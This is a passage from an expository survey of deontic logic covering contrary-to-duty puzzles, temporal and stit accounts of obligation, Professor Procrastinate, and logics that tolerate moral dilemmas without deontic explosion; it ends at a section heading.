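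Won's solution distinguishes rules from judgments. A normative rule, such as "help your neighbours", contributes to the ranking and still applies after someone breaks it. A normative judgment identifies the best option that the facts leave open. English uses "ought" for both. The rule is that someone called for jury service ought to serve, but if she was the victim of a similar crime, she may reasonably judge that she ought not to. In Chisholm's case, C1 to C3 are rules and together produce the ranking. C4 removes the worlds ranked 0 and 1, so the correct judgment is that the man ought not to tell his neighbours. Since C1 is a rule and this is a judgment, aggregation cannot combine them into a duty to turn up unannounced.

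This gives the right answer about the firefighter, but has the drawback of treating "ought" as ambiguous. Won leaves open how listeners work out which sense a speaker intends. Hansson's semantics already gave the same judgment, O(not t|not g), so Won mainly adds an account of when we may rely on it. That depends on when a fact removes a world from consideration. "He does not go" is also true of the man who could still catch tonight's train, and in his case it should not remove the worlds in which he goes.

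### Carmo and Jones's ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who published versions of their logic between 1997 and 2022, build this question into it. In their system O(B|A) means that in any context where A is fixed, B is obligatory if it is possible. They then distinguish two ways for something to be fixed:

- It is *actually fixed* if it can no longer be otherwise, given what the people involved have decided to do.
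- It is *necessarily fixed* if it would be fixed whatever they had decided.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) describes these as truth in all "actual versions" and in all "potential versions" of the current world. Each has its own unconditional obligation. If O(B|A) is true, A holds in all actual versions, and B and not B each hold in some actual version, then B is an actual obligation. If the same conditions hold for potential versions, B is an ideal obligation. This is factual detachment with a restriction of the kind DeCew wanted. Because B and not B must both be possible, a person can either fulfil the obligation or violate it.

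The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example about a promise, and the same steps apply to Chisholm's set. C1 to C3 become O(g|T), O(t|g) and O(not t|not g), where T is any logical truth. We also assume that the man has decided not to go, so not g is actually fixed. He could have decided otherwise, so going remains potentially possible, with or without telling. He has not yet phoned, and could still do so or not.

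1. Not g is actually fixed, and t and not t are both actually possible. With C3, it follows that he has an actual obligation not to tell them.
2. T is fixed in every sense, and both going and staying are potentially possible. With C1, it follows that he has an ideal obligation to go.
3. C2 requires him to tell them if he goes. Ideally, then, he ought either to stay at home or to tell them. Combining this with the duty to go gives an ideal obligation to go and tell them.

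He has violated the ideal obligations, and nothing contradicts the actual one. The logic also avoids the pragmatic oddity, because aggregation applies only within each kind of obligation. If bad weather had stopped the trains, going would not have been potentially possible, and he would have had no ideal obligation to go. The logic therefore distinguishes the firefighter from the man whose duty has lapsed.

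The difficulty arises when the man has decided to stay at home but could still catch the train. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether his ideal obligation, to go and tell his neighbours, or his actual obligation, not to tell them, should guide him, and finds every answer unsatisfactory. Both can't guide him, since he cannot tell them and also not tell them. If neither does, the logic does not help him decide. If only the ideal obligation does, the actual one seems to have no purpose. If only the actual obligation does, he is guided by an obligation he has only because he decided not to go, though he can still change his mind. Intending to neglect a duty should not be enough to stop that duty from guiding him.

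Carmo and Jones could reply that an intention alone does not make anything fixed, and that staying at home becomes fixed only when the last train leaves. This seems right about the example, but they would then have to give up explaining "actually fixed" in terms of what people have decided. According to the encyclopedia, the example involves only one kind of obligation, and the two duties are in force at different times.

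### What follows from Carmo and Jones's conditions

A separate difficulty concerns the mathematics. Carmo and Jones's models contain a function that lists, for each context, the propositions that are obligatory in it. A context is a set of worlds, those compatible with whatever we are taking as fixed. Their papers place various conditions on this function, including the following:

| Condition | What it requires |
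|---|---|
| 5(a) | Nothing impossible is obligatory. |
| 5(b) | If two propositions are true in the same worlds of a context, either both are obligatory there or neither is. |
| 5(c) | If two propositions are obligatory in a context, so is their conjunction. |
| 5(d) | If a proposition is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either the proposition is true or the narrower context does not obtain. |
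| 5(e) | An obligation persists in any narrower context in which it is still possible to fulfil it. |
| 5(f) | If a proposition is obligatory in each of two contexts, it is obligatory in the context that combines them. |

All of these look reasonable, but Kjos-Hanssen had already found that 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) together have an absurd consequence. Suppose the man ought to go, and let p be any unrelated proposition, such as "he paints his fence".

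1. Going is obligatory, so by 5(e) it is obligatory in the narrower context "he goes or does not paint".
2. The only worlds outside that context are those in which he stays at home and paints. By 5(d), it is therefore obligatory overall that he goes or paints.
3. By 5(e), this is still obligatory given that he does not go, because he can still paint.
4. Given that he does not go, "he goes or paints" amounts to "he paints". By 5(b), he ought to paint his fence.

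Any breach would thus create a duty to do any unrelated thing. To repair this, Kjos-Hanssen assigns 5(d) and 5(e) to two different conceptions of obligation. On the first, everything true in all the ideal worlds of a context is obligatory, which allows 5(d) but requires a weaker 5(e). On the second, a proposition is obligatory only if it is true in exactly those same worlds, which allows 5(e) but not 5(d).

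*Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, April 2026) identifies a problem that arises without 5(d) and affects Carmo and Jones's most recent system, from 2022. Suppose James is taking an exam graded A, B, C, D or F, from best to worst. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C.

| Step | Grades in the context | What the grade ought to be | Reason |
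|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A | assumption |
| 2 | C, D | C | assumption |
| 3 | A, B | A or C | step 1 and 5(b), since C is not in the context |
| 4 | C, D | A or C | step 2 and 5(b), since A is not in the context |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | A or C | steps 3 and 4, and 5(f) |
| 6 | B, C, D | A or C | step 5 and 5(e), since C is still possible |
| 7 | B, C, D | C | step 6 and 5(b), since A is not in the context |

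Once an A is out of reach, James ought to get a C, although he could get a B. Kjos-Hanssen calls this a weak form of deontic explosion. It makes a mediocre result obligatory rather than everything, but it would still be terrible advice from a teacher.

Hansson's ranking blocks the argument at step 6. When all four grades are available, A is the best, so "A or C" ought to be true. Once A is no longer available, B is the best, and getting a B makes "A or C" false. Rational monotony lets us carry a duty over to a narrower context only if that context was permitted, and missing an A was not permitted. 5(e) requires only that the duty can still be fulfilled, which is too weak for contrary-to-duty reasoning because the narrower context there is always one that should not have arisen.

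Kjos-Hanssen also classifies every finite model of the 1997 system, which consists of 5(a) to 5(e). There are only three kinds:

- Nothing is obligatory in any context.
- In each context, the only obligations are propositions already true throughout it, so nobody can violate any of them.
- There is a single forbidden world. A proposition is obligatory in a context if it is true in at least one world there and in every world there except perhaps the forbidden one.

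Only the last kind is of interest, and it can express only a duty to avoid one particular world. Going is obligatory overall only if the man goes in every world except perhaps one. But Chisholm's story needs at least two worlds in which he stays at home, one where he tells his neighbours he is coming and one where he does not. So no finite model of the 1997 system can make C1 true and also leave him a choice about telling once he has decided to stay.

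Kjos-Hanssen verified these results in Lean, a computer program that checks each step of a proof. This makes an error in the derivations very unlikely, but it does not show that the assumptions about James's grades are fair. Those assumptions seem hard to reject, so the more natural response is to weaken 5(b), 5(e) or 5(f). Carmo and Jones had already weakened 5(c) in later versions, requiring a conjunction to be obligatory only if it is possible in the context. The classification does not cover systems with this weaker condition, and Kjos-Hanssen leaves open whether a similar classification exists for them. The exam derivation still applies to those systems if they keep 5(b), 5(e) and 5(f), because it does not use 5(c).

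## Do time and choice explain the puzzle away?

Carmo and Jones separate the man's two duties by treating them as different kinds of obligation. A simpler explanation is that there is only one kind, and his duties change as his options run out. He ought to tell his neighbours he is coming while he can still go, but he ought not to tell them that once he can't. Greenspan wrote about the dating of "ought" statements in 1975, and in the early 1980s van Eck built a logic around the idea, as did Loewer and Belzer.

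These logics distinguish the time when a duty is in force from the time when the person must act. Broersen and colleagues give the example of being obliged now to go to the dentist tomorrow.

### A promise on a timeline

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to a promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday whether or not you help. You ought not to apologise on Saturday if you keep the promise, but you ought to if you break it, and you do break it. *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox* (Rönnedal 2018) formalises such cases by combining the dyadic operator with temporal operators.

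We need a tree of possible histories to say when a duty lapses. Each history is a complete course of events, and two histories can share a past and then diverge. Loewer and Belzer call a sentence settled at a time if it is true in every history that matches the actual one up to and including that time. On Monday it may already be true that you will break a promise due on Friday, but this is not settled, because you keep the promise in other histories with the same past. It is settled by Friday night.

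Suppose the four possible histories have this ranking, with 0 the best:

| Rank | Friday | Saturday | Open on Monday? | Open on Friday night, after the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | You help. | You do not apologise. | yes | no |
| 1 | You help. | You apologise. | yes | no |
| 2 | You do not help. | You apologise. | yes | yes |
| 3 | You do not help. | You do not apologise. | yes | yes |

In Loewer and Belzer's semantics, something ought to be the case at a given time if it is true in all the best histories still open then. On Monday the best open history is ranked 0, so you ought to help and ought not to apologise. On Friday night the best open history is ranked 2, so you ought to apologise.

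The two kinds of detachment now apply at different times. On Monday, deontic detachment derives a duty not to apologise on Saturday from the duty to help. Factual detachment does not yet apply, because the breach is not settled. By Friday night the breach is settled, so factual detachment gives a duty to apologise, while deontic detachment no longer applies because the duty to help has lapsed. You never have a duty to apologise and a duty not to apologise at the same time, so there is no contradiction. There is also no pragmatic oddity, because you are never obliged both to help and to apologise.

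Conditional duties seem pointless without factual detachment but lead to contradictions with it, a problem van Eck called the dilemma of commitment and detachment. Requiring the breach to be settled answers this dilemma, but a settled breach may not be enough. In Rönnedal's logic, the rule about apologising must also still be in force on Friday, which does not follow from its being in force on Monday. Loewer and Belzer add that the condition must be "ethically sufficient", meaning that no other settled fact would change the verdict. They cite the Riggs case, in which a man claimed an inheritance from the grandfather he had murdered. The will was valid, which is normally a reason to let the heir inherit, but the court held that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

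Programmers have a practical reason to put times into norms, because contracts and specifications contain deadlines. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider, 2021) attaches time intervals to norms and includes a "reparation" operator for what is required after a breach.

A drawback of this approach is that whatever is settled becomes obligatory. On Friday night you have broken your promise in every open history, so it ought to be that you broke it. Loewer and Belzer accept this consequence even for historical atrocities. They reply that this "ought" is for deliberation, and nobody can deliberate about the past. For passing judgment they define a backdated "ought", based on the histories that were open at some earlier time. On Friday night we can therefore still say that, as of Monday, you ought to have helped. This is a reasonable way to record a violation, but it means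 that the firefighter who has missed the last train had a duty to go and no longer has one.

### Breaches with no time gap

An apology comes after the broken promise, but in Forrester's puzzle the murder and its gentleness occur together. Before the murder, nothing is settled, and Smith ought simply not to murder Jones. Afterwards, both the murder and how gently he did it are settled. So there may be no moment at which Smith has an unconditional duty to murder gently.

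A defender of the temporal answer can welcome this result. The conditional duty holds throughout, so a brutal murder is still worse than a gentle one, and Smith never acquires a duty to murder anyone. If he has given Jones a fatal poison, Jones's death is settled, but Smith ought to relieve the pain if he still can.

Prakken and Sergot's example of the dog and the warning sign is harder, because the sign should be up while the dog is there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a contradiction in Rönnedal's logic:

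1. There ought to be no dog, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. By deontic detachment, there ought to be no sign.
2. There is a dog. What is already the case can no longer be otherwise, so this is settled.
3. If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. By factual detachment, there ought to be a sign.

In this logic, the ban on dogs and the presence of a dog are enough to produce a contradiction. Once the dog's presence is settled, there is a dog in all the best open histories, so it cannot also be true that there ought to be no dog. Adding the same date to every sentence does not remove the contradiction, and giving the sentences different dates, as in the promise case, would misstate the rule.

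One reply is that there is a small time gap after all. If it takes an hour to remove the dog and a minute to put up a sign, the dog's presence for most of that hour is already settled, so the owner ought to put up the sign now and have the dog gone within the hour. This is sensible advice, but it implies that the ban is not in force during that hour, even though the owner seems to be breaking it throughout.

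Using Loewer and Belzer's logic, we could also reply by giving the ban a different "ought". We could date the ban to before the dog arrived or, if a dog has always lived there, use their "ideal" obligation, which doesn't depend on the facts. The ban and the duty to put up a sign are then compatible. But this brings back a distinction between ideal and actual obligations, and the temporal answer was appealing largely because it seemed to need only one kind.

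### What an agent's choices guarantee

Time determines which histories are open, but people control only some of the branching. Stit logic (from "sees to it that") adds agents and their choices to the tree. At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the open histories into groups, one for each action. The agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history in the group for the action they choose. Which of those histories comes about depends on chance and on other people.

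John Horty used this framework to distinguish what ought to be from what someone ought to do. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, explain the difference with a gamble. You have five dollars, which you can keep or bet. If you bet, you end up with either ten dollars or nothing. In the best history, you bet and win, so if "ought" concerns only the best histories, it ought to be that you bet. But without knowing the odds, nobody would conclude that you ought to bet.

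Horty therefore ranks actions instead of individual histories. As Pigozzi and van der Torre describe it, one action is better than another if all its possible outcomes are at least as good as any outcome of the other, and the reverse is not true. An agent ought to see to it that A if all their best available actions guarantee A. Betting could turn out better or worse than keeping the money, so neither action outranks the other, and the agent has no duty to bet or to refrain.

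Horty also considers two drivers heading towards each other on a narrow road. They will collide if both swerve or if neither does, and they have no time to communicate. Neither driver has a duty to swerve, because swerving does not guarantee that they avoid a collision. After a crash in which neither swerved, one driver may say "I ought to have swerved", which is true given what the other driver did but does not imply that the driver was to blame.

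For CTD reasoning, stit logic can specify who has each duty. Pigozzi and van der Torre restate Chisholm's puzzle with two agents, the second of whom should punish the first for failing to do something and should not punish them otherwise. In the library, the reader has the duty to return a book and the librarian has the duty to issue a fine. In Paul Bartha's version of stit logic, you are by definition obliged to see to something if it is settled that there is wrongdoing unless you do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the four sentences about the promise are consistent in his system.

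But not every CTD obligation belongs to an agent. The encyclopedia describes a car whose doors ought to be closed when someone is in it, and whose warning light ought to come on if they are not. The temporal answer handles this example easily, since the light comes on just after the doors should have been closed. But stit logic needs an agent who sees to it that the light comes on. One could say that the warning system has the duty, or that an "ought" without an agent is meaningless. The encyclopedia describes both replies as doubtful. Giving the duty to the car's designers would be more natural, but that changes the subject from what should happen in the car to what someone should have built.

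### Professor Procrastinate

A CTD obligation can also require action before the breach. Chisholm's man would normally phone his neighbours before setting out, so when he has to decide about the call, it is not yet settled that he will stay at home. This raises the question of whether the fact that he will stay at home matters to what he ought to do about the call. Loewer and Belzer's version of the story avoids this difficulty because Arabella decides whether to call her grandmother only after she has bought, or failed to buy, a train ticket to visit her.

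Moral philosophers discuss this question using a character called Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith published the first version in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a well-known one in 1986. In theirs, an editor invites the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing will prevent him. Horty gives the outcomes these values:

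| Does he accept? | Does he write the review? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10 |
| no | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 4 |
| yes | no | 0 |

Accepting corresponds to telling the neighbours, and writing the review corresponds to going. Possibilists say the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do, while actualists say he ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better.

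The temporal answer favours possibilism. The professor's failure is not yet settled when he replies to the editor, so the best open history is still the one worth 10, and he ought to accept. Loewer and Belzer draw a similar conclusion about Arabella. Suppose that buying the ticket without calling would be worse than doing neither, and that she is not going to call. They deny that, while she could still call, it follows that she ought not to buy the ticket.

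Horty's logic can give different verdicts depending on which of the professor's choices we consider. If we include his later choice about writing, his best strategy is to accept and write, so he ought to accept. If we consider only his reply to the editor, accepting leads to an outcome worth 10 or 0, and declining leads to one worth 5 or 4. Neither action is better than the other, so he has no duty either way. This still differs from the actualist verdict that he ought to decline, because it leaves open whether he will write the review. To reach the actualist verdict, we have to assume that he will not.

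The case for doing so is that following the possibilist's advice would lead to the worst outcome. In Smith's version, the professor agrees to comment on a student's job talk but never does, and the student gets no job offer. A friend who knew this would happen would surely advise the professor to decline. The same reasoning seems right for prudential choices. Christopher Woodard argues that someone who would be too afraid to board a plane should not waste money on a ticket, even though they could board it.

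Possibilists reply that these examples support only a conditional duty to decline, given that the professor will not write the review. The friend's advice can be good even if it is false. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, he ought to turn right, but we should not tell him to.

Possibilists also object that actualism lets people escape duties by having bad characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who could refrain from killing anyone, but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today. This implication is a good reason to reject the principle that any true prediction about one's own conduct can generate a duty. It is a weaker reason to think the professor ought to accept, since declining an invitation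 wrongs nobody.

Securitism, a middle position, bases what a person ought to do on what he can ensure now. If the professor would write the review if he firmly resolved today to do so, his record of delay is no excuse for declining. If no resolution he could make today would have any effect tomorrow, he should treat his later failure much as he would an event outside his control, and decline. This seems the most useful standard for someone deciding what to do, though a logic for it must represent the effects of present intentions as well as which histories are open. *Probabilism* instead treats the future as open and claims to reconcile the intuitions behind actualism and possibilism.

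Jackson and Pargetter's own actualism also implies that a person can have incompatible duties. Of the two replies he can give the editor, the professor ought to decline, but of the longer courses of action available to him, he ought to accept and write the review, and he cannot do both. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter deny that this refutes actualism. If the professor did accept and write, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would have had no duty to decline. He can therefore still avoid violating any duty.

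To hold this view, Jackson and Pargetter must deny that a duty to accept and write the review implies a duty to accept. That implication is an instance of inheritance, which Forrester's puzzle had already called into question.

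## Can two duties truly conflict, and what must a logic give up to say so?

Professor Procrastinate could avoid violating any duty by accepting the invitation and writing the review, but someone in a genuine moral dilemma will violate a duty whatever they do. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) describes a famous example from the Second World War, in which a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's feels obliged both to support the French army against Nazi Germany and to stay at home with his ill mother. *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas* (Straßer, 2010) gives a more symmetrical case, in which Anne and Bob are about to drown and a rescuer has time to save only one of them. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus had used a similar example in which the two are identical twins.

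In the symmetric case of the twins, the same duty to save lives applies twice with equal force. Someone who doubts that dilemmas exist therefore cannot explain it away as they could the student's case, by saying that one duty was weightier and the student did not know which, or that "ought" means one thing for patriotic duties and another for family duties.

### Arguments for dilemmas

Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that conflicts of duty differ from conflicts of belief. If you discover that two of your beliefs cannot both be true and abandon one, nothing of it remains. But if you fulfil one of two conflicting duties, you may reasonably regret not fulfilling the other, even if you are sure you chose well. Williams took this regret as evidence that the other duty was still in force.

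An opponent can reply that people also regret harm for which they were not at fault. Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that a bystander would not. The rescuer may likewise grieve for Bob without having wronged him. Promises give the argument from regret more support, because someone who breaks one promise to keep another often owes an apology, and a duty to apologise usually presupposes a breach. But perhaps they owe only an explanation for disappointing an expectation they raised. Regret therefore seems compatible both with the view that duties truly conflict and with the view that they don't.

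Marcus argued in 1980 that moral dilemmas do not make a moral code inconsistent. She imagined a game in which two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict if a red ace meets a black two, but the players may finish the pack without a conflict. Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people can obey all of them. By this standard, a moral code that requires saving lives is consistent even though sometimes two people are drowning and only one can be saved.

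This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it concerns the code as a whole. It leaves open which statements about the rescuer's duties are true once both twins are in the water.

### Arguments against dilemmas

The logician Lou Goble sets out two standard arguments against dilemmas in his chapter for the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2013). One of them combines aggregation with the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it:

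1. The rescuer ought to save Anne, and she ought to save Bob.
2. By aggregation, she ought to save both.
3. Since "ought" implies "can", she can save both.
4. But she cannot save both, so step 1 is false.

The other argument uses inheritance and axiom D. In the circumstances, saving Anne means not saving Bob. If we extend inheritance to cover what the circumstances make unavoidable, a duty to save Anne implies a duty not to save Bob. By axiom D, the rescuer then has no duty to save Bob.

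Anyone who believes in dilemmas must therefore reject a principle from each argument. Axiom D is the obvious one to reject in the second, because it denies that duties conflict. In the first, Williams and Marcus rejected aggregation. Rejecting it is plausible for promises, since someone who has made a promise to each of two people has never promised anyone to do both things.

E. J. Lemmon had instead rejected "ought implies can" in 1962. The firefighter who missed the last train seems to support Lemmon, since he still has a duty to go but no longer can. But the firefighter could have gone if he had set out earlier, whereas the rescuer could never have saved both twins. We could therefore accept the firefighter's duty and still hold that nobody has a duty they were never able to fulfil.

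Opponents of dilemmas also need an account of what the rescuer ought to do. They usually say that she ought to save Anne or Bob, but has no duty to save either one in particular. If she saves one, she has done everything she ought to do. Some add, following W. D. Ross, that the two original duties were only *prima facie*, meaning that they hold unless something outweighs them. This answer gives the right practical advice. Whether it leaves anything out depends on the original point of disagreement, whether the rescuer has failed Bob.

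### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Giving up axiom D and "ought implies can" makes conflicts consistent, but it does not prevent deontic explosion, which Chisholm's set also produces once axiom D is gone. Let A be "the rescuer saves Anne". She ought to save Anne, and because she ought to save Bob, she also ought not to save Anne. In a deontic explosion, these two obligations together imply that B is obligatory, where B is any sentence.

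| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA and O(not A) | the conflict |
| 2 | O(A and not A) | line 1, aggregation |
| 3 | OB | line 2, inheritance, because a contradiction entails every sentence |

If B is "the rescuer burns down the boathouse", then she ought to burn it down, and by the same reasoning she ought not to. A legal code with one undetected conflict would require and forbid everything.

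The derivation relies on aggregation, inheritance and the principle of classical logic that a contradiction entails everything. Rejecting any one of these blocks it. The difficulty is to do so without losing inferences that we need, and logicians often test proposals on an example that Horty took from Bas van Fraassen, who credited it to Robert Stalnaker:

1. Smith ought to fight in the army or do civilian service.
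2. Smith ought not to fight in the army.
3. So Smith ought to do civilian service.

Smith might have a legal duty to fight or do civilian service, and a religious duty not to fight. These duties do not conflict, because he can fulfil both by doing civilian service. Let f be "Smith fights" and s be "Smith does civilian service". In SDL, aggregation combines O(f or s) and O(not f) into O((f or s) and not f), and Os follows by inheritance.

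A logic that allows conflicts cannot simply add this pattern of inference as a rule while keeping inheritance. Suppose that Smith ought to fight and also ought not to. By inheritance, he ought to fight or burn down the barracks. Since he ought not to fight, the new rule implies that he ought to burn down the barracks. The argument about civilian service has the same form, so its form alone cannot justify its conclusion.

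### Dropping aggregation

Goble uses the name P for a logic that keeps inheritance and "ought implies can" but has no aggregation. One interpretation allows several standards for which worlds are best. OA is true if, by at least one standard, A is true in all the best worlds. The rescuer ought to save Anne by one standard and Bob by another, but no standard requires her to save both, so the conflict doesn't imply that everything is obligatory.

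P does not support the argument about Smith. Suppose that he fights and does no civilian service in the worlds that are best by one standard, and does neither in the worlds that are best by another. Then O(f or s) is true by the first standard and O(not f) is true by the second, but no standard requires civilian service.

A defender of P could say the missing conclusion, Os, is redundant, since Smith will do civilian service anyway if he does what the two premises require. Horty replies that a logic should describe a person's duties as well as guide their choices. If everyone who ought to do civilian service ought to enrol in a training course, we need Os to infer that Smith ought to enrol.

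A natural compromise is to allow aggregation only when both duties can be fulfilled together. This restores the argument about Smith. But the rescuer ought to save Anne and ought not to, and inheritance gives two further duties:

- She ought to save Anne or burn down the boathouse.
- She ought not to save Anne, or else to burn down the boathouse.

More exactly, the duties are O(A or B) and O(not A or B). She can fulfil both by burning down the boathouse (B), so the restricted rule combines them. The combination is logically equivalent to B, so she still ought to burn down the boathouse. Under this rule, a single conflict makes everything possible obligatory, which is hardly better than the original explosion and much worse than the limited one in Carmo and Jones's system.

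Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan avoid this by controlling the order of steps. In their logic, we may combine compatible duties and then draw consequences, but we may not combine the consequences. The logic therefore allows the argument about Smith, which combines duties first, and blocks the argument about the boathouse, which combines them too late. To enforce the order, they use one operator for premises and another for conclusions. Goble objects that "ought" has the same meaning throughout the argument about Smith, and that whether a conclusion follows should not depend on the order of the steps used to reach it.

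### Restricting inheritance

Goble's DPM logics restrict inheritance instead. If A entails B, we may infer OB from OA only if A is also permitted. A is permitted when not O(not A), so the inference works only for unconflicted duties. In the simplest of these logics, DPM.1, aggregation still turns the rescuer's conflict into O(A and not A), but nothing further follows, because a contradiction is never permitted.

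DPM.1 thus has impossible duties. Goble's DPM.2 keeps "ought implies can" by also restricting aggregation, so that we can combine two duties only if their combination is permitted. Strasser and colleagues prefer to require that each duty be permitted separately. Suppose that someone ought to do A, ought not to do A, and ought to do B. If doing both A and B is permitted, Goble's rule lets us derive a duty to do both, but the conflict about A prevents this under Strasser and colleagues' rule.

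The argument about Smith now needs another premise, for example that he is permitted to do civilian service and refuse to fight. Goble thinks the story already implies this. That seems right, but someone has to notice it and add it. Strasser and colleagues point out that deciding which permissions to add takes reasoning that the logic does not represent. In a complicated set of norms, a user might add a permission for A without noticing that the norms imply O(not A). This produces an ordinary contradiction, from which everything follows.

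Goble raises a further problem with an example about Roberts, who has two duties:

- He ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service.
- He ought not to pay federal taxes, but to volunteer to help the homeless.

The duties conflict over taxes, but it still seems that Roberts ought to register and ought to volunteer, since nothing counts against either. In the DPM logics we cannot infer both. If the first duty is unconflicted, inheritance applies to it and implies that Roberts ought not to do what the second requires. The second is then conflicted, and we cannot infer that he ought to volunteer. So for at least one duty, we can infer neither the controversial part nor the harmless part.

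Abandoning inheritance altogether would be worse, because if Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song, it would no longer follow that he ought to tell a joke. Goble also considers a system called BDL, which accepts aggregation, the argument about Smith and the inference about Jones without restriction. BDL avoids explosion because it does not let us add an unrelated alternative to a duty, so a duty to fight does not imply a duty to fight or burn down the barracks. In BDL, a conclusion about what ought to be can contain only what appears in the duties in the premises.

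BDL gives up the rule that logically equivalent sentences are always interchangeable after O. It allows only basic substitutions, such as reversing the order of a conjunction. Goble regards this restriction as ad hoc without a better account of which substitutions to allow. BDL also had no semantics when he proposed it.

### Changing the underlying logic

Paraconsistent logics reject the principle that a contradiction entails everything, so they can keep both aggregation and inheritance. The rescuer then has an impossible duty to save Anne and not save her, but no duty to burn down the boathouse.

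There are several ways to build such a logic. In relevant logics, a conclusion must be connected to its premises, so a contradiction about Anne does not entail an unrelated claim about the boathouse. Graham Priest's logic LP allows a sentence to be both true and false. If A is both, then "A and not A" is also both, while B may be only false, so B does not follow.

The argument about Smith is invalid in both kinds of logic. Suppose that in some ideal world "Smith fights" is both true and false, and "Smith does civilian service" is only false. Then "Smith fights or does civilian service" and "Smith does not fight" are true there, but "Smith does civilian service" is not. The inference also fails for statements that aren't about duties. Even if we know that Smith either fights or does civilian service, and that he does not fight, it does not follow that he does civilian service.

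Defenders have two main replies. Some say "or" is ambiguous, and the first premise means "it ought to be that if Smith does not fight, he does civilian service". The conclusion then follows by the K schema. Others say we tacitly assume that "Smith fights" is not both true and false in the ideal worlds. We can add this assumption as a premise if the logic has an operator for "is not both true and false".

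Goble argues that this operator brings back the original problem, because it lets us define a stronger negation, "it is purely false that A". If someone ought to do A and also ought to make A purely false, everything is obligatory again. A defender would have to show that duties never conflict in this stronger way, and the rescuer's case makes that hard to believe.

A paraconsistent logician might ask why anyone who accepts that a contradiction entails everything should object to a logic in which a conflict of duties makes everything obligatory. Goble answers that there seem to be real conflicts of duty but no true contradictions. For those who agree, changing the whole of logic to allow for the rescuer's conflicting duties is a large concession, particularly if they must also give up the argument about Smith.

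### Applying the strong rules provisionally

In the DPM logics, we must state that a duty is unconflicted before we can draw consequences from it. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens and others developed, let us assume that a duty is unconflicted until the premises give us reason to doubt it. An adaptive logic has three parts: a weak logic whose rules always apply, a list of abnormalities to avoid where possible, and a strategy for withdrawing conclusions when abnormalities appear.

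Strasser and colleagues take a DPM logic as the weak part and count each conflict of the form OA and O(not A) as an abnormality. In DPM, if A entails B, then OA implies that either OB is true or A is conflicted. The adaptive logic lets us infer OB on the assumption that A is not conflicted. In the argument about Smith, only the last step needs an assumption:

| Line | Formula | Reason | Assumption |
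|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(f or s) | premise | none |
| 2 | O(not f) | premise | none |
| 3 | O((f or s) and not f) | lines 1 and 2, aggregation | none |
| 4 | O(not f and s) | line 3, equivalence | none |
| 5 | Os | line 4, inheritance | "not f and s" is not conflicted |

Nothing in the premises casts doubt on the assumption, so the conclusion stands. Explosion fails because its proof assumes that a duty is unconflicted when the premises entail that it is not.

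The choice of strategy matters in the case of the twins. Straßer derives "the rescuer ought to save Anne or Bob" in two ways, once by assuming that the duty to save Anne is unconflicted and once by assuming the same of the duty to save Bob. The premises imply that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Under a cautious strategy, reliability, we reject both assumptions and lose the conclusion. Under a bolder one, minimal abnormality, we assume as few conflicts as possible, so at least one of the assumptions holds. We can then keep the conclusion because it follows from either. Straßer prefers this strategy because the rescuer plainly ought to save one of the twins, although *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts* notes that it makes the logic computationally more complex.

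If the premises contain no conflict, these adaptive logics have exactly the same consequences as SDL. This is their main advantage over the DPM logics, which require users to add permissions by hand. Adaptive logics built on DPM still cannot handle the Roberts example. Goble shows that one built on P can, because P already lets us separate the uncontroversial parts of Roberts's duties.

Goble also has a philosophical objection. Suppose we learn that Smith ought not to do civilian service either. The adaptive logics now withdraw the conclusion that he ought to do it. Goble sees no reason for this, because the new duty could extend the conflict to civilian service. More generally, these logics treat conflicts as abnormal. From a duty to do A, they let us infer provisionally that there is no duty not to do A. People who think that conflicts are an ordinary part of life may reject this presumption,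 though it seems sensible for someone checking a legal code that its drafters intended to be consistent.

The table compares the proposals, with "yes" meaning that the inference goes through.

| Approach | What it gives up or restricts | Avoids explosion? | Smith ought to do civilian service? | Roberts ought to register and to volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmon's proposal | "ought implies can" | no | yes | yes |
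| P | aggregation | yes | no | yes |
| P with aggregation of compatible duties | some aggregation | no | yes | yes |
| DPM logics | inheritance from conflicted duties | yes | with an added permission | no |
| BDL | substitution of equivalent sentences | yes | yes | yes |
| Paraconsistent logics | a principle of classical logic | yes | no | yes |
| Adaptive logic based on DPM | permanence of conclusions | yes | yes, provisionally | no |
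| Adaptive logic based on P | permanence of conclusions | yes | yes, provisionally | yes |

### Van Fraassen's imperatives

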